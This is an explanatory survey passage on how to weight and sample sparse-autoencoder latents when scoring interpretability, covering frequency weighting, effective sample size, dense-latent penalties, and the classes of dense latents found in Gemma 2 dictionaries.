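Real dictionaries don't always split latents so cleanly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes splitting from absorption, in which the general latent survives but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues found an example of absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. A latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" in a larger dictionary that had a separate latent for that name. If only one of the two latents fires on each female word, the summed frequency is still unchanged. Bussmann and colleagues propose Matryoshka dictionaries, in which the part containing the general latent is trained to reconstruct the activations without the more specific latents. This encourages the general latent to keep firing. If it also fires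 on "Lily", the "Lily" latent adds its own frequency to the sum, so the subject gets more weight.

Combining concepts in one latent can reduce the summed frequency. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) describes a dictionary that could represent two features with two latents, or with three that never fire together: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both. Suppose each feature is present on 10% of tokens and both are present on 4%. Two latents have a summed frequency of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, and three have 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.16. L0 is lower with three because only one latent fires, instead of two, on tokens where both features occur. Frequency weights therefore protect against simple splitting, but not against every way a dictionary can rearrange the same information.

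The new latents may also miss some of the tokens that the old one covered. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, then checked how often the latent fired on them. The average rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, but only between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Latents in wider dictionaries thus seem to cover their apparent subjects less completely, so the ten-for-one calculation is an idealisation.

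### Why a uniform sample can miss most of the weight

Evaluators can count the firings of every latent in one pass through a corpus, but scoring is expensive, so they usually score a sample. In the invented dictionary, each uniform draw has a 99.6% chance of missing group C. The chance that 100 draws all miss it is

0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

About 67% of such samples would contain nothing from a group that accounts for 46% of firings. This makes estimates of the frequency-weighted share very unreliable, though it hardly affects estimates of the unweighted share. If a sample has 90 latents from A and 10 from B, with the usual fraction of each interpretable, the frequency-weighted estimate is 69%, well above the true 49.1%. If it has 90 from A, 9 from B and 1 from C, the C latent carries 69% of the weight, so the estimate is about 22% if that latent is uninterpretable and 91% if it is interpretable.

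The effective sample size describes how much information is left after unequal weighting. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives it for independent values with the same variance σ² and fixed weights. Their weighted average has variance σ² Σᵢ wᵢ² / (Σᵢ wᵢ)². An unweighted average of nₑ values has variance σ²/nₑ. Setting the two equal gives

nₑ = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where the sums run over the sampled latents. It equals n when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single latent has nearly all the weight. For the sample with one C latent, Σᵢ wᵢ is 0.435 and Σᵢ wᵢ² is 0.0909, so nₑ is about 2. A hundred scored latents are then worth about two. Owen gives an even more extreme case from a simulation of project delays, where 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of 4.9 and one of them carried 43% of the weight.

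A high nₑ does not show that a sample is good. The sample without any C latents has an nₑ of 21, ten times higher, because it lacks the most uneven weights. As Owen points out, the formula also treats weights as unrelated to the values, but a weighted share differs from an unweighted one exactly when they are related. nₑ is best calculated from the weights of the whole dictionary before any latents are scored. In the example, the average squared weight is about 54 times the square of the average weight, so a uniform sample would need roughly 5,400 latents, more than half the dictionary, to reach an nₑ of 100.

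### Sampling by weight or by group

One remedy is to draw latents in proportion to their weight. Each draw selects latent i with probability qᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ, and the plain average of the scores then estimates the weighted share, because its expected value is

Σᵢ qᵢsᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ = S_w

Sampling latents in proportion to their weights already applies the weights, so the evaluator should not apply them again. For frequency weights, drawing at random from a list of every firing in the corpus has the same effect. In the example, 100 draws would include about 17 from A, 37 from B and 46 from C. Group C has only 40 latents, so some will be drawn more than once. The evaluator needs to score each of these only once but should count its score every time it is drawn. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, the same as for any percentage near 50% from 100 independent draws.

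A sample drawn for one weight can give an imprecise estimate under another. To estimate the unweighted share from this sample, an evaluator would have to weight each latent by 1/pᵢ. The 17 draws from A would then dominate the estimate, and the effective sample size would fall to about 21.

Stratifying and reweighting is more flexible. The evaluator divides the dictionary into groups by weight, scores a sample from each, and combines the group averages s̄_g using each group's total weight W_g:

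estimated S_w = Σ_g W_g s̄_g / Σ_g W_g

Suppose the evaluator scores all 40 latents in C and 30 each from A and B. The frequency-weighted share then has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is better than the 5 points from drawing in proportion to frequency. The same 100 scores also give the other three shares, with standard errors between 1.4 and 5 points, simply by changing the group totals. For the unweighted share alone, a uniform sample would do better, at 3.4 points instead of 5. (In a real dictionary the weights also vary inside each group, so the evaluator has to use narrow groups or weight the latents within them.)

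Sampling latents by group gives a weighted share for the dictionary only if the groups cover the whole dictionary and the evaluator reweights them. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* drew 50 latents from each of three frequency bins, and 12% of the scored latents passed its main criterion. That figure can't be converted into a frequency-weighted share for the dictionary because the bins left out the most frequent latents.

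Tian and colleagues reweighted their latents to test whether wider dictionaries looked less sensitive only because their latents fired at different frequencies. They calculated an average frequency distribution across dictionaries, then gave more weight to latents from frequency ranges that were underrepresented in a given dictionary and less to those from overrepresented ranges. Sensitivity still declined with width. This reweighting controls for frequency when comparing dictionaries, whereas a frequency-weighted share deliberately counts frequent latents more.

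Reweighting also can't recover latents that an evaluator has filtered out. Tian and colleagues required at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and dropped latents that often stopped firing on shortened text. These filters excluded 51% of the sampled latents in the 65,000-latent dictionaries and 79% in the million-latent ones. Their weights could match the remaining latents to a common frequency distribution, but could not show how the excluded ones would have scored.

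## Weighting by how often a latent fires

Someone who uses a dictionary to read a model enters a prompt and looks at which latents fire. They will see a latent that fires on 30% of tokens 300,000 times as often as one that fires on one token in a million. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues argued from this that firing frequency is the correct weight. The hope is that the latents active on a random prompt from the pretraining distribution will tend to be interpretable, and a uniform average over the dictionary doesn't measure that. Removing an uninterpretable latent that fires constantly also helps the user more than removing one that hardly ever fires, but both removals raise the uniform average equally. The team had previously sampled latents uniformly and left out those too rare to score.

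The word-pair dictionary from the last section, with its unweighted share of 97%, is the extreme case of their argument. Its very high L0 would reveal the problem, but a dictionary with a normal L0 can have a milder form of it. Suppose that a dictionary of 131,000 latents has an L0 of 60, and that 40 uninterpretable latents each fire on half of all tokens. Those 40 lower the unweighted share by only 0.03 percentage points, but they make up 20 of the 60 latents active on an average token, so the frequency-weighted share can't exceed 67%.

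### Tokens, firings and prompts

The argument from a random prompt leaves open how the reader samples latents from it. Let L be the number of latents active on a token and K the number of those that are interpretable. The frequency-weighted share is a ratio of two expected counts:

S_w = E[K] / E[L]

A reader who picks a random token, and then a random latent active on it, instead finds an interpretable one with probability E[K/L]. Suppose that half of all tokens have 10 active latents, 9 of them interpretable, and the other half have 90, of which 45 are interpretable. The ratio of expected counts is 27/50, or 54%. The average share per token is (90% + 50%)/2, or 70%. In general,

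S_w − E[K/L] = Cov(L, K/L) / E[L]

The gap is zero in a TopK dictionary, where L is fixed, but usually nonzero in a Gated or JumpReLU one. McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 with a loss that penalises the squared difference between a token's number of active latents and a fixed target, which should narrow the gap.

A reader may also look at one list of all the latents that fire anywhere in a prompt, where a latent that fires on 30 tokens appears only once. If firings were independent, a latent of frequency p would appear in the list for a 100-token prompt with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is practically 1 for the dense latents in the last section's invented dictionary (p = 0.30) and 4.9% for the rarest group (p = 0.0005). The dense latents then have about 20 times the weight of the rare ones, compared with 600 times under frequency weights, and the interpretable share is 70.8%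 instead of 49.1%. In real text a latent's firings cluster in certain passages, so the exact figure would differ, but the choice between tokens and prompts still matters. Smith and colleagues motivate their weight with a random prompt but calculate it from tokens.

### A penalty on the spread of frequencies

Smith and colleagues needed the weighted score because they wanted to remove dense latents from JumpReLU dictionaries, and doing so would barely have changed a uniform average.

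The usual training penalty does not discourage dense latents in particular. Averaged over tokens, an L0 penalty of strength λ on a dictionary of M latents is

λ Σᵢ pᵢ = λMp̄

where p̄ is the mean firing frequency. The penalty depends only on this mean. Take two dictionaries of 1,000 latents. In one, every latent fires on 2% of tokens. In the other, 20 latents fire on 50% of tokens and the remaining 980 on about 1%. Both have an L0 of 20 and pay the same penalty, so whichever reconstructs the activations better wins. If a few dense latents help with reconstruction, training will produce them and make the other latents rarer to compensate. TopK training has the same blind spot, since K fixes the number of active latents and not how the firings are divided among them.

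The remedy was to add a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. A penalty of this kind has the form

λ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second is small for latents that fire much less often than p₀ and dominates for those that fire much more often. The total penalty rises with pᵢ at a rate proportional to 1 + 2pᵢ/p₀. With p₀ = 0.1, this factor is 1.02 for a latent firing on 0.1% of tokens, almost the same as under the L0 penalty alone, but 11 for a latent firing on half of tokens. During training, the frequencies are estimated from each batch of text.

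A squared term alone would have been simpler. Smith and colleagues rejected it because the mean of the squared frequencies equals the squared mean plus the variance:

(1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ² = p̄² + Var(p)

With the mean held fixed, such a penalty minimises the variance, which narrows the distribution of firing frequencies from both ends. It barely penalises rare latents for firing more often, so the dictionary would lose its rare latents as well as its dense ones. Keeping the linear term leaves the low-frequency end roughly unchanged.

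### What the weighted scores showed

Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents from scratch on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using instruction-tuning data. They compared the new penalty, at two settings of p₀, with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK dictionaries over a range of L0 values.

For the interpretability score, an explainer model explained a latent using its strongest examples, examples from each part of its activation range and random text where the latent did not fire. A scorer model then used the explanation to estimate, on a coarse scale, how strongly the latent fired on the most active token in each new passage. The score was the Spearman rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

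The penalty suppressed the dense latents without noticeably changing the rest of the frequency distribution. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU dictionaries at the same L0, but it still compared well with TopK and Gated dictionaries.

The uniform averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK dictionaries scored slightly higher and the JumpReLU variants slightly lower. The frequency-weighted averages were more informative. They fell as L0 rose for nearly all the dictionaries, as one would expect if less sparse dictionaries mix more concepts into each latent. The exceptions were the dictionaries with the new penalty, whose weighted scores rose beyond a certain L0. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this rise and did not investigate it. At lower L0 values, Gated dictionaries had the best weighted scores.

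Interpretability scores fell as firing frequency rose, at every level of sparsity, in both the standard JumpReLU dictionaries and those with the new penalty. The penalised dictionaries still had some latents that were both frequent and interpretable.

These results are a good reason to report the weighted average, since it revealed a difference that the uniform average had hidden. They are weaker evidence that the penalised dictionaries are better. Smith and colleagues did not test them on practical tasks such as steering the model, and another experiment in the same update shows that a dictionary can become more useful while its weighted score falls. The team finetuned existing dictionaries on chat data, in some cases after resetting some of the latents to random values. With resetting, the weighted score could fall below that of the original dictionary, yet the finetuned dictionary was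 still better at detecting harmful requests. One possible reason they give is that the reset latents had much less training than the ones they replaced. The older latents could also raise the score without being useful for the task.

### Whether frequent latents are harder to interpret

Frequency weighting lowers the interpretable share only if frequent latents score worse, so its effect depends on how general that finding is. McDougall and colleagues, largely the same team, tested this again in dictionaries for the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B. They measured frequencies over about 51 million tokens and used a detection score instead of the correlation. Frequent latents were again less interpretable at the four layers they examined, but only slightly.

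The two studies cover different ranges of frequencies. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team trained all the released dictionaries with a frequency penalty that kept high-frequency latents from forming. We can't infer from a weak trend among latents that fire on fewer than 10% of tokens how steep the trend would be above that. The penalty also limits how much weighting by frequency can change the result. In a dictionary with an L0 of 50, a latent that fires on 10% of tokens accounts for 0.2% of all firings, while one that fires on 50% would account for 1%.

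Part of the trend may come from the scoring. Both methods show the scorer some passages on which the latent does not fire, and these are hard to find for a dense latent. If a latent fired independently on 30% of tokens, only about one in 44,000 30-token passages would contain no firings. For a latent that fires on 0.05% of tokens, more than 98% of passages would contain none. With rare latents, the scorer can therefore compare passages where the latent fires with passages where it doesn't, which is easy, but with dense ones it may have to distinguish strong firings from weaker ones. Some dense latents could score low as a result, even if they represent something simple.

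Evidence from outside language models is mixed. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, and found instead that latents that fired on more images tended to be more interpretable. Dreyer and colleagues note that this contradicts the common assumption that sparsity promotes interpretability. They trained TopK dictionaries with 30,000 latents, 64 of them active per image, on several CLIP models, and scored each latent's interpretability by its clarity, which is how similar the 20 images that most strongly activate it look to one another. Clarity was less strongly related to firing frequency than to peak activation, with which it had a correlation of 0.75 in one model. The relationship with frequency was clear only when firing rates were on a logarithmic scale.

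However, clarity probably favours frequent latents. With 64 of 30,000 latents active, the average latent fires on 0.21% of images, or about 107 of the 50,000 in the test set. Clarity is scored on a latent's 20 strongest firings, which are the top 2% for a latent that fires on 1,000 images but include even the weakest for one that fires on 20. Frequent latents could therefore have higher clarity without being clearer overall. Smith and colleagues drew examples from the whole activation range, which gives frequent latents no such advantage.

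The earlier finding that almost none of the high-frequency latents for Boltz-1, the protein-structure model, were clearly interpretable suggests the opposite, but "high frequency" meant something different there. The dictionary has 2,048 latents, of which 256 are active on each token, so the average latent fires on 12.5% of tokens and would count as dense in a language model. The observation was also informal and came from an abandoned design, without a published count. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* also shows that its language-model judge relied mainly on which amino acids were highlighted. A simple rule using only those amino acids was right in 36% of trials, against 34% for the judge. A frequent latent that tracks some aspect of a protein's shape could easily fail such a test.

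For language models, the evidence suggests that frequent latents get lower interpretability scores, but it comes from one team and from automated scores that may underrate dense latents. The CLIP result is no strong reason to doubt this evidence, but it shows that whether frequent latents score higher or lower can depend on which firings the evaluator looks at.

### Does the penalty hide the problem?

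Smith and colleagues were unsure whether removing dense latents is a good idea. They described the splitting mentioned in the last section as "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug", and added that the same could be happening in Gated dictionaries.

A commenter on the update took the objection further, suggesting that dense latents might be the axes of a multi-dimensional feature that the model uses on most text. Each latent would then fire often and look uninterpretable on its own, although together they would describe something real. Breaking them up could take the dictionary further from the features the model uses, even while its interpretability scores improved. The commenter also saw no principled reason why the spread of frequencies should matter, whereas the ordinary sparsity penalty is at least linked to the length of the shortest description of the activations.

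*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* supports the first part of this. It reports that the dense latents of dictionaries trained from different random seeds span the same subspace, although the individual latents differ.

In one reply, the team said that something pathological of this kind was quite plausible, and that it had released the penalty as an idea for others to try, without confidence that the penalty was superior. In another, the team agreed that the penalty might have the wrong target, but argued that ad hoc training methods have often worked well in machine learning as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter accepted this but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure what people care about.

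Splitting a latent into pieces with the same score leaves the frequency-weighted average unchanged, so such splitting can't explain why the penalised dictionaries' weighted scores improved at high L0. Either their frequent latents were easier to understand, or the pieces got better scores because they were rarer. The commenter worries about the second possibility, which could arise, for example, from the shortage of non-firing passages for dense latents. Scoring rare and frequent latents on equally difficult contrasts would help to separate the two explanations.

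### Dependence on the corpus

A latent's firing frequency depends on the corpus, so the weighted share does too. Suppose a dictionary with an L0 of 50 has 500 latents for medical terms. If each fires on one token in 100,000 of web text, together they account for 0.01% of firings there. If each fires on one token in 100 of clinical text, they account for 10%. The weighted share could then differ noticeably between the two corpora, even though the latents and their scores are the same.

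When Smith and colleagues compared ways of training dictionaries for chat models, their averages gave more weight to latents that fire often in chat. They describe the results as hard to interpret because the scores depended so much on the dataset. If two groups report different weighted shares on different text, the difference could come from the text alone.

Because the weights depend on the corpus, a team that wants to monitor a medical chatbot can use clinical text to get a figure for its own application, which is more useful to it than an average over web pages. But changing the corpus can't make up for what the dictionary failed to learn. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that training on broad text makes a dictionary with a fixed number of latents use them for frequent, generic patterns. They trained JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma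 2 models using only the text of 195,000 clinical questions and answers, and report better reconstruction and more interpretable latents. A general dictionary could still have a high weighted share on clinical text if its generic latents are readable, even when the medical content is left in the error term, which has no latents and therefore gets no weight.

### Weak and strong firings

Frequency also counts every activation above zero as one firing, however small. Many latents fire strongly on one subject and weakly on a range of other things. Suppose a latent fires on 10% of tokens. In a tenth of those firings, the text is about bridges and the activation is 20. In the rest, the text has no common subject and the activation is 1. The latent gets a weight of 0.10, of which 0.09 comes from firings that the explanation "bridges" doesn't cover.

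One fix is to weight by summed activation instead. The weight is then the average activation over all tokens,

wᵢ = E[aᵢ] = pᵢmᵢ

where mᵢ is the latent's average activation when it fires. For the bridge latent this is 0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.29. The bridge firings provide 0.20 of that, or 69%, although they are only 10% of the firings. The weights are comparable between latents only if all decoder directions have the same length. Otherwise the evaluator has to multiply each activation by the length of its direction.

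A different weight for the whole latent does not say which of its firings the explanation fits. For that, the evaluator has to score the firings as well. Let sᵢ(t) be 1 if the explanation of latent i fits its firing on token t, and 0 if not. The share of all activation that has a correct explanation is

Σᵢ Σₜ aᵢ(t)sᵢ(t) / Σᵢ Σₜ aᵢ(t)

The bridge latent would now contribute 0.20 to the numerator and 0.29 to the denominator. Nobody can check every firing, but an evaluator could estimate the fit separately for several bands of activation strength.

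*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which studies TopK dictionaries for images, already uses parts of this approach. It takes the class of image on which a latent fires most often and calculates the share of the latent's activity that falls in that class. It reports this "purity" both by number of images and by activation strength. If a latent fires at strength 5 on ten pictures of dogs and at strength 1 on ten pictures of various other things, its purity is 50% by number and 83% by strength. However, the final figure is an equal average over all latents that fire at all, so latents that fire more often don't count for more.

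Most language-model scores are closer to a plain count of firings than to a sum of activations. Paulo and Belrose divided each latent's activations into ten bands, each holding a tenth of the firings, and averaged the intruder accuracy over the bands. Their score therefore gives weak and strong firings equal weight, though they also report the accuracy for each band. The choice of weighting can matter when comparing types of dictionary. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) finds that explanations of transcoder latents remain more accurate than those of SAE latents at weak activations. A comparison weighted by summed activation would give that advantage less weight.

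Weighting by summed activation won't necessarily raise the interpretable share. Suppose that in the invented dictionary, latents in groups A and B always fire at strength 1 and those in group C at strength 2. The group totals become 4.5, 9.6 and 24, and the interpretable share is 15.81/38.1, or 41.5%, which is lower than the frequency-weighted 49.1% because the dense latents are also the strongest. A large activation also doesn't guarantee a large effect. When Dreyer and colleagues deleted latents from CLIP in order of activation strength, they found signs that some of the most active ones contributed nothing to the model's output or even counteracted it.

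### Rare latents that matter

The most serious objection to frequency weighting is that it gives almost no weight to latents that almost never fire but matter a great deal when they do, such as Templeton and colleagues' latents for deception and bioweapons. Suppose a dictionary with an L0 of 50 has 1,000 such latents, each firing on one token in a million. Together they account for 0.002% of all firings, far less than any realistic sampling error in the weighted share.

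The Boltz-1 study documents a latent that responds to a histidine (an amino acid) in a short motif found in kinases, a family of enzymes. The latent detects nine of the motif's 23 occurrences in a corpus of 196,175 amino acids, and in proteins that contain the motif it fires strongly nowhere else. Those nine detections are among roughly 50 million firings in the corpus. A biologist might well value this latent above hundreds that respond to a common amino acid wherever it occurs, but it would barely affect a frequency-weighted average.

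How damaging this is depends on what the dictionary is for. One commenter on the update by Smith and colleagues suggested that many people had been excited about SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. For that purpose, a rare uninterpretable latent matters as much as a common one, and perhaps more, since a dangerous behaviour may be rare. For measuring how readable the model is on ordinary text, the low weight is correct. Reporting both averages, as Smith and colleagues recommend, at least keeps rare latents from being overlooked.

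Neither average singles out the latents that matter for safety, but an evaluator can give them more weight by measuring frequencies on text where the behaviour of concern occurs. If the same 1,000 latents each fire on one token in 500 in a collection of dangerous requests, and L0 is still 50, they account for 4% of firings. The other 96% will come largely from latents for grammar, formatting and other features common to all text. Weighting each latent by how much more often it fires on the dangerous requests than on ordinary text would remove most of these common latents from the average.

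Even then, the average covers only latents that exist, so it cannot account for a latent the dictionary is missing. Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the activation vectors) and with single latents from their dictionaries. The probe was almost perfect, even on types of request absent from its training data. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Finetuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The information was in the model's activations, but no single latent captured it well.

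## What the most frequently firing latents represent

A frequency-weighted share depends heavily on a small group of dense latents. Most of the detailed evidence on what these latents represent comes from Sun and colleagues, who studied dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B. Based on their figures, the dictionary for layer 25, the model's last, has about 105 dense latents, each firing on more than 10% of tokens. They make up only 0.6% of the dictionary but together add at least 10.5 to L0.

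*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports a much more extreme case, a JumpReLU dictionary for a Pythia model in which 10.18% of latents fire more than 90% of the time. If such a dictionary had 10,000 latents, over 900 of these dense latents would be active on an average token. A frequency-weighted share would then measure the dense latents almost entirely.

### By-products of training or real signals

Dense latents have two main explanations. They may be by-products of training that represent no particular signal, with the dictionary using a few of them to fit whatever the sparse latents leave over. Alternatively, the model may carry some information on most tokens, and the dictionary needs dense latents to reconstruct it. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a workshop paper, described the question as open but presented evidence that dense latents represent real signals.

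To test the two explanations, Sun and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text. They found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, which contains every direction that some combination of those latents can produce. They then removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. As a control, they trained a third dictionary after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

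The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control, at sizes of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. This suggests that training does not produce dense latents regardless of the data. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps and did not fall with longer training.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something specific in the activations, but it doesn't show what that is. The dense subspace probably holds much more variance than the control subspace, which could explain part of the difference. Many sparse features might also overlap in the same few directions, in which case removing those directions would prevent dense latents even if there were no single dense signal. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are a noisy mixture of sparse features.

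*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dense latents are unusually similar in direction to b, the fixed vector that the dictionary adds to every token's reconstruction. A latent pointing along b would mostly adjust this shared part, which could be useful on most tokens without corresponding to anything a reader could name.

### Two latents for one line

Most dense latents come in antipodal pairs, whose two members have nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so each latent can only push the reconstruction in one direction. If a quantity in the model varies both above and below some middle value, the dictionary needs a second latent to represent the other side.

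To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each latent's encoder direction eᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ with those of every other latent:

antipodality of i = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

If both cosines are −0.95, the product is about 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2, in an earlier layer of Gemma and in both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

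Dorrell shows why an idealised dictionary would do this. For a quantity x that varies along one direction, the best fixed offset is the median of x when the sparsity penalty is small. If x is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, the median is that minimum, and one latent is enough because every other value lies above it. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the median, and the dictionary needs two latents with opposite directions. A third latent never helps, even if x has a separate cluster of very high values.

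At most half of all tokens can lie on either side of a median, so neither latent in such a pair should fire on more than 50% of tokens. Dorrell points out that this matches the dense latents in Sun and colleagues' study. However, the Pythia dictionary and the dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) contain latents that fire on more than 90% of tokens. If a latent fires on 97% of tokens, a partner that never fires with it can fire on at most 3%. Latents that fire on more than 90% of tokens may simply compensate for a badly placed offset, which would make them by-products after all.

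The pairing comes from the dictionary's design. Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear when activations can be negative. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes a dictionary that allows negative activations, and shows a single latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. The signal remains dense, however. If one latent that can take either sign replaces a pair that never fires together, its frequency is the sum of theirs, so the line as a whole keeps the same weight in a frequency-weighted share.

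### Six classes of dense latents

Sun and colleagues used automated tests to sort the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes. They chose the cutoffs for illustration and do not expect the tests to be perfect.

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or input | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
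| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 for predicting when the latent fires |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |
| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text | Over 75% of steering flips in the intended direction |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
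| Nullspace | Directions with little effect on token scores | Over 0.2 of the encoder's length in the last ten singular directions |

One position latent in layer 5 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs. Adding extra line breaks for formatting does not change its behaviour, so it seems to follow real paragraphs and not just newline characters. It makes sense for a model to carry such information on every token, because predicting a full stop, for example, depends on how far into the sentence the token is.

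In layer 2, one latent of a pair fires on words that carry much of the meaning, and the other fires on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". For many dense latents in early layers, whether a token is a meaningful word predicts firing with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The principal-component class is small. One antipodal pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction with the most variance. Dense latents did not cover the other leading components in the same way, though Sun and colleagues had thought they might. The two latents have no obvious meaning, and changing the dictionary's size or L0 neither removed them nor produced many more.

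### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Context-binding latents, mostly in the middle layers, fire on long stretches of text about one idea, but the idea changes from text to text. For example, a pair of latents in layer 12 separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To check whether these latents affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues gave it passages of at least 400 tokens and had it continue each one without steering. They then removed the pair's subspace from the activations and steered them towards one latent or the other, at twice the strength that latent had shown earlier in the passage. A language model judged whether each continuation was closer to text on which the first latent had fired or to text on which the second had, or whether this was unclear. A flip is a change in this judgement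 between the unsteered and steered continuations, and it counts as correct if it goes in the direction of the steering.

For several pairs, most flips were correct, with 81.5% correct for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for one in layer 12. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, 2% to 5% of the judge's judgements were "unclear" when it compared continuations with examples from the same passage, but 53% to 80% were "unclear" when the examples came from other passages.

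These pairs are the best cases, so the results don't show how common the behaviour is. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that each latent may represent one very abstract property that a reader can't identify. But if so, it is surprising that steering brings up such specific ideas from the passage. They suggest that the latents help the model keep track of which idea is active, but don't claim to have shown how.

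### Latents that act on the output

In the last layer, some dense latents are easier to understand from their effect on the model's predictions. The unembedding matrix turns the final activation vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by this matrix shows which tokens the latent promotes or suppresses.

Alphabet latents are dense only in the last layer, layer 25. Of the 114 latents that passed the alphabet test there, 21 are dense, and they make up 20% of all the dense latents in that dictionary. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Other alphabet latents are more specific and fire much less often, such as one for tokens beginning with "Br" that fires on 0.6% of tokens.

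The nullspace class is larger. Its latents align with the ten directions of activation space that the unembedding amplifies least, as ranked by a singular value decomposition. About 0.4% of the latents at layer 25 qualify. Of these, 75% are dense, and they make up 40% of all dense latents in the dictionary. The cutoff is fairly low, since a latent can qualify with about 4% of its squared encoder length in those ten directions.

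A direction that hardly changes the logits directly can still affect the prediction through normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the activation vector by its size. A large component in the nullspace makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks the components that determine the logits. Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 98%. If a nullspace component doubles the vector's length, the logits become 2 and 0, and the probability drops to 88%. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the prediction is less certain, so its entropy is higher.

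Sun and colleagues found a pair of nullspace latents whose combined activation correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions. Ablating the pair's direction lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when they held the normalisation factor fixed, as expected if the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence. Some nullspace latents changed entropy far more than a control group of 50 random latents, but others had almost no effect, so this mechanism doesn't explain all of them.

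The nullspace may also affect predictions more directly, although Sun and colleagues, following earlier work, describe it as having little direct effect on the next token. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families by replacing the part of the final activation vector in the lowest 5% of singular directions with its average. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the prediction and the loss several times as much on average, even with the normalisation factor held fixed.

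Xu's explanation is that a prediction often depends on a small difference between a few plausible tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". The lowest singular directions carry a large share of that difference, although they matter little for the rest of the vocabulary. The effect is uneven, and the total change was larger than random in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model. Xu did not test Gemma or individual latents, and the lowest 5% contains many more directions than the last ten. Still, the result is another reason not to dismiss nullspace latents as padding for the reconstruction.

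### Dense latents in a transcoder

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) include an informal note by Chen and Batson on the ten densest latents of a much larger dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, each of which can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, many related to tokenisation or grammar. One latent responds to content words, one to newlines, one to commas and another to places where a sentence or clause might end.

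Chen and Batson were surprised that these latents existed at all, because a dictionary of 30 million latents might have split them into rarer ones. Because the latents had not been split, they suspected that all ten have some interpretable role. This is a reasonable guess, but the latents could equally have remained because they are useful for reconstruction in a way nobody can describe.

The transcoder's dense latents did not form antipodal pairs. The two most opposite in meaning, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for tokens that might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson see no reason to expect pairs, because a transcoder latent represents a step in a computation and the model need not have a step with the opposite effect. SAE latents instead reconstruct a position on a line, so two of them can each cover part of it. The note supports the view that dense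 latents can be meaningful, but it does not confirm Sun and colleagues' classes, most of which have no clear counterpart among the ten latents.

### The right subspace with the wrong axes

Sun and colleagues write that they have "explained less than half of dense SAE features". Layer 25 is better covered than most, since alphabet and nullspace latents could make up as much as 60% of its dense latents if the two classes don't overlap. The classification comes mainly from one model, with one dictionary per layer. Later work such as Dorrell's and Xu's has done more to explain the geometry of dense latents than to classify the unexplained ones.

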